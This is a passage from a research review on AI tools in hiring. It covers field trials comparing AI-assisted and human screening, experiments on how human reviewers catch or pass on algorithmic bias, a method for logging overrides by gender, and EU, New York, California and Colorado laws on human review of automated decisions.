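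Hiding the names reduced the gap at least as much as showing the AI score. An employer concerned only about bias at this stage could get a similar result without buying software, but it can't hide an applicant's gender at a face-to-face interview.

The researchers also combined the two experiments in a simulation and estimated that using AI both to evaluate applications and to advise evaluators would raise women's share at the 90th percentile of ratings by 7.7 points, or 160%. Those numbers imply a starting share of about 5%, so roughly seven in eight of these applicants would still be men. In another simulation, women did worse with AI than without it only once the AI's bias against them reached about 25%. That result assumes that evaluators would rely on a biased score as much as a fair one, and that applicants wouldn't learn of the bias.

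The trial compares assisted ratings with unaided ones, and the human stage was properly randomised. The trial's weakness is that it measured ratings rather than hires. The employer made offers to several applicants, but far too few to compare men with women.

The other trial in *Better Together* followed applicants one stage further, to a final interview. First, 1,108 people applying for four technical jobs completed an interview with an AI. The researchers then randomly divided the applicants between recruiters who saw a report on the AI interview and recruiters who didn't. Hiring managers interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had chosen them.

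Among those shortlisted with the help of the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of the others. Only 140 people reached this stage, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. One recruiter reviewed all 266 applicants in the comparison group for one of the jobs, so some of the difference could reflect the skill of individual recruiters rather than the report. Two of the four researchers had ties to micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

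Recruiters without the report still saw a software-generated score for each résumé, so the trial compares two kinds of assistance. Its main results don't show whether the report helped women or men more, but they suggest that experience mattered. In the trial where most applicants dropped out, the third of completers who gained the most places when ranked by the AI interview instead of the résumé score had an average of 2.7 years of experience, compared with 5.6 years for the third who lost the most places.

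### Letting an algorithm choose whom to interview

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested an algorithm that a large company had trained on past applications to predict which candidates for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In randomly selected cases, the algorithm's choice of whom to interview overrode that of experienced human screeners. The interviewers did not know which candidates the algorithm had picked.

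Candidates the algorithm picked but the screeners would have turned down were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates both would have picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The company hired more people and better ones, so the screeners had been rejecting many strong candidates.

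These gains came mainly from what Cowgill calls non-traditional candidates, including graduates of less prestigious universities and people with no relevant experience or no employee referral. Cowgill also counts women and racial minorities among the non-traditional candidates the company hired more often because of the algorithm.

Cowgill argues that the algorithm could outperform the screeners whose decisions it learned from because they were biased but inconsistent. If they had always rejected graduates of lesser-known universities, the company would have had no record of how such people performed in interviews, and the algorithm would have learned to reject them too. But a screener in a good mood might let one through to an interview. Over thousands of applications, enough of these exceptions could accumulate for the algorithm to learn that such candidates often interviewed well.

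The same theory predicts that an algorithm trained on the choices of consistently biased screeners will preserve their bias or make it worse. Employers therefore can't rely on the result if their past decisions followed a strict rule, such as interviewing only graduates of certain universities. Even when screeners are inconsistent, Cowgill expects algorithms to reduce bias more often than they eliminate it.

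Cowgill also found that screeners deferred to the algorithm when they learned what it had recommended. This was a good decision, because the algorithm predicted interview results and job acceptance so well that the screeners' opinions added almost nothing. Cowgill found no group of candidates whom the screeners judged better than the algorithm did. As with the job test that Hoffman and colleagues studied, the employer would have gained little from encouraging people to disagree with the software. But neither result would hold for a model less accurate than the people using it.

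Cowgill also warns against judging an algorithm by the weight it gives each characteristic. Suppose an algorithm marks down inexperienced applicants, selecting them at 0.8 times the rate of experienced ones, while human screeners select them at only 0.5 times the rate. Replacing the screeners with the algorithm would help inexperienced applicants, even though an auditor might object to how it weights experience. In the trial, the algorithm often raised the chances of groups it marked down, or lowered the chances of groups it favored.

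The trial mainly compared automated screening with unaided human screening, and people then interviewed candidates from both groups. It measured offers, acceptances and performance at work, an unusually complete set of outcomes. But the randomised comparison didn't test whether human review made the algorithm's choices fairer, and results for software engineers at one company may not apply elsewhere.

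Employers can also design an algorithm to seek out unfamiliar candidates, rather than rely on screeners' inconsistency to find them. Li, Raymond and Bergman compared two kinds of résumé-screening model. One learned only from past results and picked the applicants with the best predicted chances. The other raised the scores of applicants it had little information about, so that the firm could learn how such people performed.

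Suppose the records suggest that one applicant has a 30% chance of being hired, based on 500 similar people, and another has a 25% chance, based on only five. The conventional model picks the first. The exploring model may pick the second, because that applicant's true chance could be much higher and an interview would help the firm find out. This approach is most likely to benefit groups that the firm has seldom interviewed. Li and colleagues found that the exploring model selected a more racially diverse group than the conventional one did.

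This evidence comes from a simulation using one firm's records. As Avery and colleagues describe it, the researchers worked out which past applicants different algorithms would have chosen, and found that these people had better prospects of being hired than those the recruiters chose. The algorithms did not affect who was interviewed, and the researchers had to estimate how applicants the firm never interviewed would have done. The simulation also cannot show how managers would react to a shortlist with more unfamiliar candidates.

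In the 2026 trial by Avery and colleagues, professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. Compared with the recruiters, the AI gave higher scores to women and to under-represented minorities, who were mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, and lower scores to men and to White and Asian applicants. Shortlisting by the AI's scores instead of the recruiters' would have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of under-represented minorities by over 7 points.

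This difference alone doesn't show whose scores were more accurate. The researchers therefore looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later, and found that the AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found work and how senior their jobs were. Careers are an imperfect measure of ability because they also depend on whether other employers discriminate. But discrimination against women and minorities would have made the AI's higher scores for them look less accurate, so it probably can't explain the AI's advantage.

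The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day, and a good or bad answer to the first question seemed to influence the scores for later ones. The AI's scores were more stable. No recruiter saw the AI's score before giving their own, so the trial can't show whether recruiters would have accepted or overruled the AI's more favourable scores for women and minorities.

### An AI interviewer and a human decision

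In the largest of these trials, the AI interviewed applicants but gave no score or recommendation. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or a phone interview with an AI. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes the study as an evaluation of "machine screening", which could mislead readers because the AI only asked the questions.

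The applicants wanted entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and 60% were women. The trial ran from March to June 2025 at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits for other firms. A third group could choose between the two interviewers, so the main comparison covers 53,660 applications, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, points out. The August 2025 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper gives these results:

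| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

All three differences are highly significant. The recruiters weren't simply lowering their standards, because people hired after an AI interview were no more likely to leave within a month. The 2026 version adds that they were no less productive.

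The AI interviews were more consistent. They covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human interviews, and more often produced the kind of conversation that led to an offer. But about 7% of them had a technical problem with the AI, and in 5% the applicant refused to continue talking to it.

The trial changed how recruiters evaluated applicants as well as who interviewed them. Recruiters in the human group evaluated interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group used a recording and a transcript to judge applicants they had never spoken to. They gave the AI-interviewed applicants slightly higher interview scores, but put less weight on those scores and more on a standardised language test. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9 or 10 percentage points when the recruiter had conducted the interview, and by 4 to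 7 points when the AI had.

Separating the interview from the decision in this way may leave less room for prejudice, because a recruiter who has not met an applicant has less of a personal impression to go on. But relying more on a test would hurt any group that does worse on it for reasons unrelated to the job. The main results combine men and women, so they don't show which effect was larger.

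The only direct evidence on discrimination in those results comes from a survey of applicants. After a human interview, 5.98% said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.30% after an AI interview (p = .02). Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and the result rests on 22 complaints in the human group and 62 in the much larger AI group. Applicants in the two groups rated the fairness of their interviews similarly.

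Applicants can lose a job because of discrimination without feeling discriminated against. They may notice a rude question from a recruiter, but they can't see how the recruiter weighs their answers afterwards. If a recruiter rejected women more often after listening to the recordings, those women might still report that the AI had treated them well.

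## Tests of ways to improve human review

The field experiments compared hiring with software to hiring without it. An employer that already has the software also needs to know how to get fairer decisions from the people who review its output. Researchers have recommended many changes to the reviewer's task but have tested only a few of them in hiring. Those tests usually counted correct decisions rather than comparing outcomes between groups.

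### What a recruiter needs in order to correct a ranking

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can change the outcome.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom.
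- *Fitting intentions*: they want to avert the risk.

Suppose a recruiter has an afternoon to choose ten people to interview from 200 applicants, and the software has ranked women lower than their qualifications deserve. The recruiter has causal power if they can invite someone from the bottom of the list, but not if the software has already sent the rejections or a manager always restores the original order.

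Epistemic access is harder to provide because the recruiter can compare one woman's CV with her rank, but a ranked list doesn't show how women as a group have fared. The recruiter also needs enough time and concentration to read beyond the top of the list. Finally, they have to want to find the software's mistakes, which is less likely if the employer rewards speed or if the recruiter shares the software's bias.

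Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions by argument, so they can't say how much each one matters in practice. But the conditions suggest why a single remedy may achieve little. For example, an explanation of the ranking doesn't help a recruiter who has no time to read it.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on people overseeing a drone. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash. A recruiter who can only confirm rejections might feel the same way. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving reviewers stimulating work and more autonomy, but its proposals came from workshops and theory rather than a trial.

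### Whether better software makes reviewers careless

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested how the quality of an AI affects the effort people put into checking it. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them their usual rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their maths, so each decision had a right answer.

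Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table shows approximate results for the other 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Recruiters followed the AI | Recruiters' decisions that were correct | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
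| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with a 75%-accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with an 85%-accurate one, and did at least as well. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people checking less when they expect the AI to be right. Suppose a recruiter thinks checking is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 20 percentage points. If checking always reveals the right decision, the recruiter will check only when the AI's recommendation leaves between a 20% and 80% chance that the applicant is good enough. A more accurate AI produces fewer of these uncertain cases, so the recruiter checks less often and misses more of the remaining errors.

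The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance (p = .52). The difference approaches significance only on a ten-point scale that also factors in recruiters' confidence (p = .05 or .06, depending on the analysis). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the result would replicate and points out that the instructions also differed, describing one AI as performing "very well" and the other "well".

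The figure for how often recruiters followed the weaker AI is also hard to believe. That AI was right 75% of the time, and recruiters reportedly agreed with it only 53% of the time but were also right 75% of the time. To do that, they would have had to overrule about 95% of its wrong recommendations and only 31% of its correct ones. People who were right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught so many of the AI's errors.

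Collins instead concludes from the experiment that an employer interested only in accuracy should have dropped the review rather than buying a worse AI. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time without review, so the recruiters' overrides lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

Dell'Acqua did not compare outcomes by race or gender. But if people check accurate software less, a model that makes fewer mistakes overall could still pass on more of its bias, because reviewers would catch a smaller share of its mistakes about one group.

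### Showing the model's reasons

Vendors and researchers often suggest that reviewers could spot unfair recommendations if they saw the reasons behind them. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 members of the public. Participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for each correct answer.

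An AI recommended an answer for every biography, and six of its 14 recommendations were wrong. The errors followed stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors. All participants saw the same recommendations, but the explanations differed:

- One group saw no explanation.
- Another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten".
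- The remaining group saw highlighted words related to gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

The explanations did not make people more accurate. Participants were right 59% of the time without an explanation, 57% when the explanation showed job-related words and 58% when it showed gendered words, and the differences were not significant. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words than when they saw job-related ones. They were no better at picking out the AI's mistakes when they made these extra overrides.

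The explanations did affect fairness. Without them, participants mistook 41% of the female professors and 22% of the male professors for teachers, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations based on gendered words reduced the gap to about 10 points. Those based on job-related words widened it, because participants became less willing to question the AI when it labelled a man as a professor.

A gap can shrink without anyone getting better at finding errors. The AI labelled six women as teachers, but three of them were professors. A participant who changes the label to "professor" for one of the professors and one of the teachers corrects one mistake and makes another. Accuracy is unchanged, but the participant now recognises more of the female professors. An employer that mainly wants to stop overlooking qualified women might welcome this, but it would also advance some people who don't meet the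 requirements.

Participants' views of the AI's fairness also affected how often they overrode it. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. A vendor could therefore easily misuse explanations, highlighting only job-related words to persuade reviewers to accept biased recommendations. The study cites other work showing that developers can design explanations to conceal a model's use of sensitive information.

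### Showing the model's bias

A more direct approach is to tell reviewers which group the model disadvantages. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 members of the public to decide whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The AI was simulated, and its recommendations were equally favourable to every group.

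The researchers calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and White prisoners and between men and women, ignoring which group they judged more accurately. The average gap was smallest with the chart, so the researchers concluded that the chart had made people fairer. But participants made more decisions in some conditions than in others, and this alone could have produced the result.

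| Condition | Decisions per participant | Average gap by race | Average gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| AI recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

The last column shows the average gap for unbiased people who judge 60% of cases correctly, about the same accuracy as the participants. One lucky guess changes a participant's gap by 25 points when they judge only four Black and four White prisoners, but by about 6 points when they judge 16 of each. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not matter, but chance alone would produce almost exactly the decline they found. The experiment therefore can't show whether the chart made anyone fairer.

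### Hiding names from people and from models

An employer can also remove the information that lets a reviewer discriminate. In the web developer trial by Avery and colleagues, hiding applicants' first names nearly closed the gap between men's and women's ratings. Dell'Acqua cites a study of orchestras by Goldin and Rouse, in which concealing players' gender during auditions led to less biased choices.

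Anonymous applications can also hurt the people they are meant to help. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme run by the French public employment service. Firms could choose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned those that did to receive résumés with or without names. Firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

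The researchers give two reasons. First, the firms volunteered, and a firm that discriminates has little reason to join such a programme. If the participants were already well disposed towards minority applicants, hiding names kept them from acting on that goodwill. Second, seeing a name can make a recruiter more lenient. For example, a recruiter might excuse a gap in someone's work history after inferring from the name that the person had faced discrimination, but mark down the same gap on an anonymous résumé.

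Hiding names therefore removes favourable as well as unfavourable treatment. It is most likely to help where reviewers are biased against a group, as in the trial by Avery and colleagues. A compulsory programme might have had better results in France because it would have included the firms that discriminate most.

Hiding group membership from a model is less reliable, because other information can stand in for it, as game results may have done in the pymetrics software. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, the gendered words came from a model that used pronouns and words such as "dance" and "engineering", and the job-related words came from a second model that shared no vocabulary with the first. Both models made the same stereotyped mistakes on the 14 biographies. Because the researchers had picked biographies on which the models agreed, the experiment shows that such mistakes can remain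 after gendered words are removed, but not how often this happens.

An employer that hides group membership from both the model and the reviewer still needs a separate record of it to check whether either treats groups differently.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Most systems show the recommendation first and then ask a person to accept or change it. This can create an *anchoring* effect, in which people adjust too little from the first figure they see. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether reversing the order helps.

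In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. Half saw an AI's assessment before judging, and the other half judged first. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Across the two experiments, incorrect advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

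Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and those who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. People who answered before seeing the AI's answer followed its mistakes less often, but they still followed some.

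None of these experiments involved hiring. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) mention an experiment on personnel selection in which people who saw an automated ranking before reading about the applicants were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their abilities than those who saw it afterwards. Satisfaction is a poor measure of fairness, and there appears to be no trial of whether judging applicants before seeing the ranking reduces disparities in hiring.

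If judging first works as intended, it will probably reduce the weight reviewers give the model, which makes hiring fairer only when the model is more biased than they are. In the earlier example, managers favour men by 5 percentage points when they decide alone. If judging first lowers the weight they give the model from 0.6 to 0.3, the gap in assisted decisions falls from 14 points to 9.5 with the model that favours men by 20 points, but rises from 2 points to 3.5 with the model that has no gap.

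Having reviewers judge applicants before they see the software's recommendation also takes time. An employer with 2,000 applications bought the software so that its staff wouldn't have to read them all, but it could still require this step for a shortlist or a random sample.

### Warnings, responsibility and training

Kupfer and colleagues tested two simple instructions in a hiring task. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants for a marketing job, and then did the same for a job managing a social services branch. A dashboard rated each applicant. For each job, the researchers set it to overrate two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one whose academic title it did not recognise.

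Some participants read a warning that similar systems had made errors and that they should check the ratings. Others read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group received only basic instructions.

The warning made people check more. In the first task, those who received it opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent twice as long reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But they didn't choose significantly better applicants. They picked 4.4 of the best five for each job, while the control group picked 4.1 for the first job and 4.5 for the second. They still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs.

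Telling people they were responsible, a reminder employers often rely on, had no clear effect on how much they checked or whom they chose. The researchers suggest that the control group may have felt responsible too, because everyone in an experiment expects to be evaluated.

The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. The control group already chose more than four of the best five applicants, so a warning could improve the result only a little. Participants who opened more pages chose better applicants in both tasks, but that may be because they were more careful people. The experiment measured mistakes in general, and none of the dashboard's errors concerned race or gender.

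In the European experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals' choices shifted towards men despite a warning that the AI could lead them to discriminate. Everyone who used that AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have discriminated more without it.

The evidence on training comes mostly from work other than hiring. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on simulated process control, in which people who encountered the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. They also describe a flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias performed better than those who had only received prompts to check the system. Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

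The closest evidence for hiring comes from Wilson and colleagues, who found that people made less stereotypical choices after taking an implicit association test, although the test didn't detectably change how they responded to biased advice. Kupfer and colleagues recommend deliberately adding errors to hiring software and pointing out the ones that reviewers miss. Experiencing errors seemed to help people in process control, but Kupfer and colleagues did not test their recommendation.

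Employers can also change the list instead of the reviewer. Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated one such change, a complementary shortlist, but nobody has yet shown how managers would respond to it.

### Logging overrides by group

Because the evidence for these measures is so limited, an employer needs to check whether human review works in its own hiring. It could start by recording, for each applicant, the model's recommendation, the reviewer's decision, and whether the reviewer opened the application. It would also record each applicant's race, sex and other protected characteristics, if provided, in a separate file hidden from reviewers.

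The log should separately record when reviewers reject someone the model recommended and when they accept someone it rejected. In this invented example, 200 women and 200 men apply, and reviewers see the model's recommendation for each. For comparison, reviewers also assess another 200 women and 200 men, chosen at random, without recommendations.

| | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
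|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends (automated decision) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Reviewer rejects someone the model recommended | 16 of 80 (20%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 2.00 |
| Reviewer accepts someone the model rejected | 12 of 120 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Final selection (assisted decision) | 76 of 200 (38%) | 124 of 200 (62%) | 0.61 |
| Selection without the model (unaided decision) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.90 |

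Reviewers overrode the model 28 times for women and 28 times for men, but most of the overrides for women were rejections and most of those for men were acceptances. Human review therefore lowered the ratio from 0.67 to 0.61. A report that gave only the number of overrides for each group would miss this difference. The ratio was 0.90 when reviewers worked unaided, which suggests that they would have been fairer without the software.

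The employer would need more data before acting on this. With 200 people in each group, chance could explain both the change from 0.67 to 0.61 and the gap between women and men in the unaided decisions. The employer would need about five times as many applicants to be reasonably confident that either difference is real. A small employer could combine several months of records, but should check each job separately because pooling can hide a disparity.

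The random sample matters because reviewers who choose when to use the software, like the recruiters Kaya and Bogers studied, may use it more for some kinds of vacancies than for others.

An override doesn't show whether the reviewer or the model was right. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish *corrective* overrides, which fix a mistake, from *detrimental* ones, which replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. Researchers can easily tell them apart in an experiment where the right answers are known, but an employer doesn't know how a rejected applicant would have performed. The employer could learn more by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants whom the model or the reviewer had rejected, using interviewers who don't know either decision. If women whom the model recommended but reviewers rejected did as well in these interviews as men whom the model rejected but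 reviewers accepted, the employer would have good reason to think that the overrides were making its hiring less fair.

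## Laws that rely on human review, and how they have worked

An employer could use such a log to learn whether its reviewers make hiring fairer. Few laws require employers to check this, although the effectiveness of several depends on it. Some laws require an employer that uses hiring software to have a competent person oversee it. Others exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions if a person is sufficiently involved. An employer required to provide oversight has a reason to choose and train its reviewers well, while one that wants an exemption needs only as much review as the exemption requires.

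### The duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if employers use it to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Under Article 14, the companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. The developer must enable the person overseeing the system to:

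- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it.

Article 26 also requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs. Neither mentions time, although a court might count time as support.

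The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that name automation bias, but it only requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of it, not to show that reviewers resist it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this does too little about causes that lie in the software's design and the reviewer's workplace. The experiments on warnings support them. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated against women despite a warning about their AI. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, students who were warned checked more but did not choose significantly better applicants.

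Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite problem, in which people choose unfairly from a fair list, as managers at the Swedish food retailer did. A reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias could still do this.

The Act also exempts a system on the high-risk list from these requirements if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means evaluating them automatically from their personal data. Most software that scores or ranks applicants profiles them, so an employer using it can't avoid the requirements by having a manager make the final choice.

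Employers don't have to comply yet, because the EU postponed the start of the duties for hiring software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

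One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the Act, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. Developers therefore have no official standard for effective human oversight of a ranking. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says they only give the EU more time.

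### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

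The word "solely" exempts assisted decisions. European data protection authorities tried to limit this exemption in guidance they revised in 2018, which warns companies against fabricating human involvement. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A manager who clicks "reject" on a batch of low scores would not meet that standard.

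The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and maintained that the bank had made the decision, while it had only supplied information.

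The Court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the applicant would lose Article 22's protection whenever a person at the bank made the lending decision. The bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to, because it hadn't decided anything.

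If courts apply the same reasoning to recruitment, a vendor's score could count as an automated decision even when a manager makes the final choice. That would depend on how closely managers follow the score, and the Court set no numerical threshold. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

A high rate of agreement with the score is imperfect evidence that managers rely on it heavily, because they might have made many of the same choices without it, like the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. To measure reliance, a court would need to know what managers choose without the score, and few employers have that information.

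### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with the ratios of selection or scoring rates by sex and race, and must notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio below four-fifths can still be legal to use under this law.

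The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules limit this to employers that do one of three things:

- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer that gives a score 30% of the weight, experience 35% and an interview 35% is therefore not covered by the law. The score will still determine who gets the job whenever applicants are equal on the other two criteria. The employer also has to judge how much the score counts, and the people using the score may not know. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant had still followed them.

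For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers (5%) had published an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice for applicants. The researchers couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer with no audit may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law's definition because managers have discretion. They call this result "null compliance".

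Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in New York are fair, since an employer with a bad result could decide that the law didn't apply and publish nothing. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective system of audits, partly because lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool.

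The city did little to check employers' conclusions. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they deter few employers if the city seldom looks for violations.

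Even if every employer complied fully, the published ratio would cover only the tool's output, not whom managers hired after seeing it. The Swedish retailer's list would have passed such an audit for ethnicity, but the managers chose a less diverse group from it. An audit can also pool data from several employers, which can hide adverse impact in individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records.

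### California and Colorado

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the new rules on automated decisions that will apply in California and Colorado from 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulations apply only when a business uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations also exclude many smaller companies, because they cover only businesses that exceed a threshold for revenue or for the personal data they handle.

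A covered business must usually let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But this requirement doesn't apply to a tool that an employer uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who thinks such a tool discriminates therefore can't count on being able to appeal to a person, even though an appeal might reveal whether it does.

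Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have applied the state's ban on job discrimination to software that makes employment decisions or helps people make them, so human review does not exempt a tool.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* protects job applicants who live in Colorado. It applies to software that makes, guides or assists a decision, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This test is closer to the research on assisted decisions than New York's is, because a score can affect an outcome without being the most important criterion. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, by the law firm Constangy, suggests that a tool that only organises applications may fall outside the law, but one whose scores or rankings affect who advances is more likely to be covered.

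To see how much the tests differ, suppose software scores 500 applicants. A manager reads the 40 highest-scoring applications in full, giving the score the same weight as experience and an interview, but only glances at the other 460 scores before rejecting those applicants. The table gives a simplified reading of how each law would apply, ignoring exceptions for small businesses and particular kinds of tool.

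| Law | The 460 rejections | The 40 applications read in full |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered | Covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Not covered, unless the manager draws strongly on the score |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered, because the manager considered only the score | Not covered, because the score counts no more than the other criteria |
| California privacy regulations | Covered | Not covered, if the manager understands the score and can overrule it |
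| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered, if the score affects the outcome |

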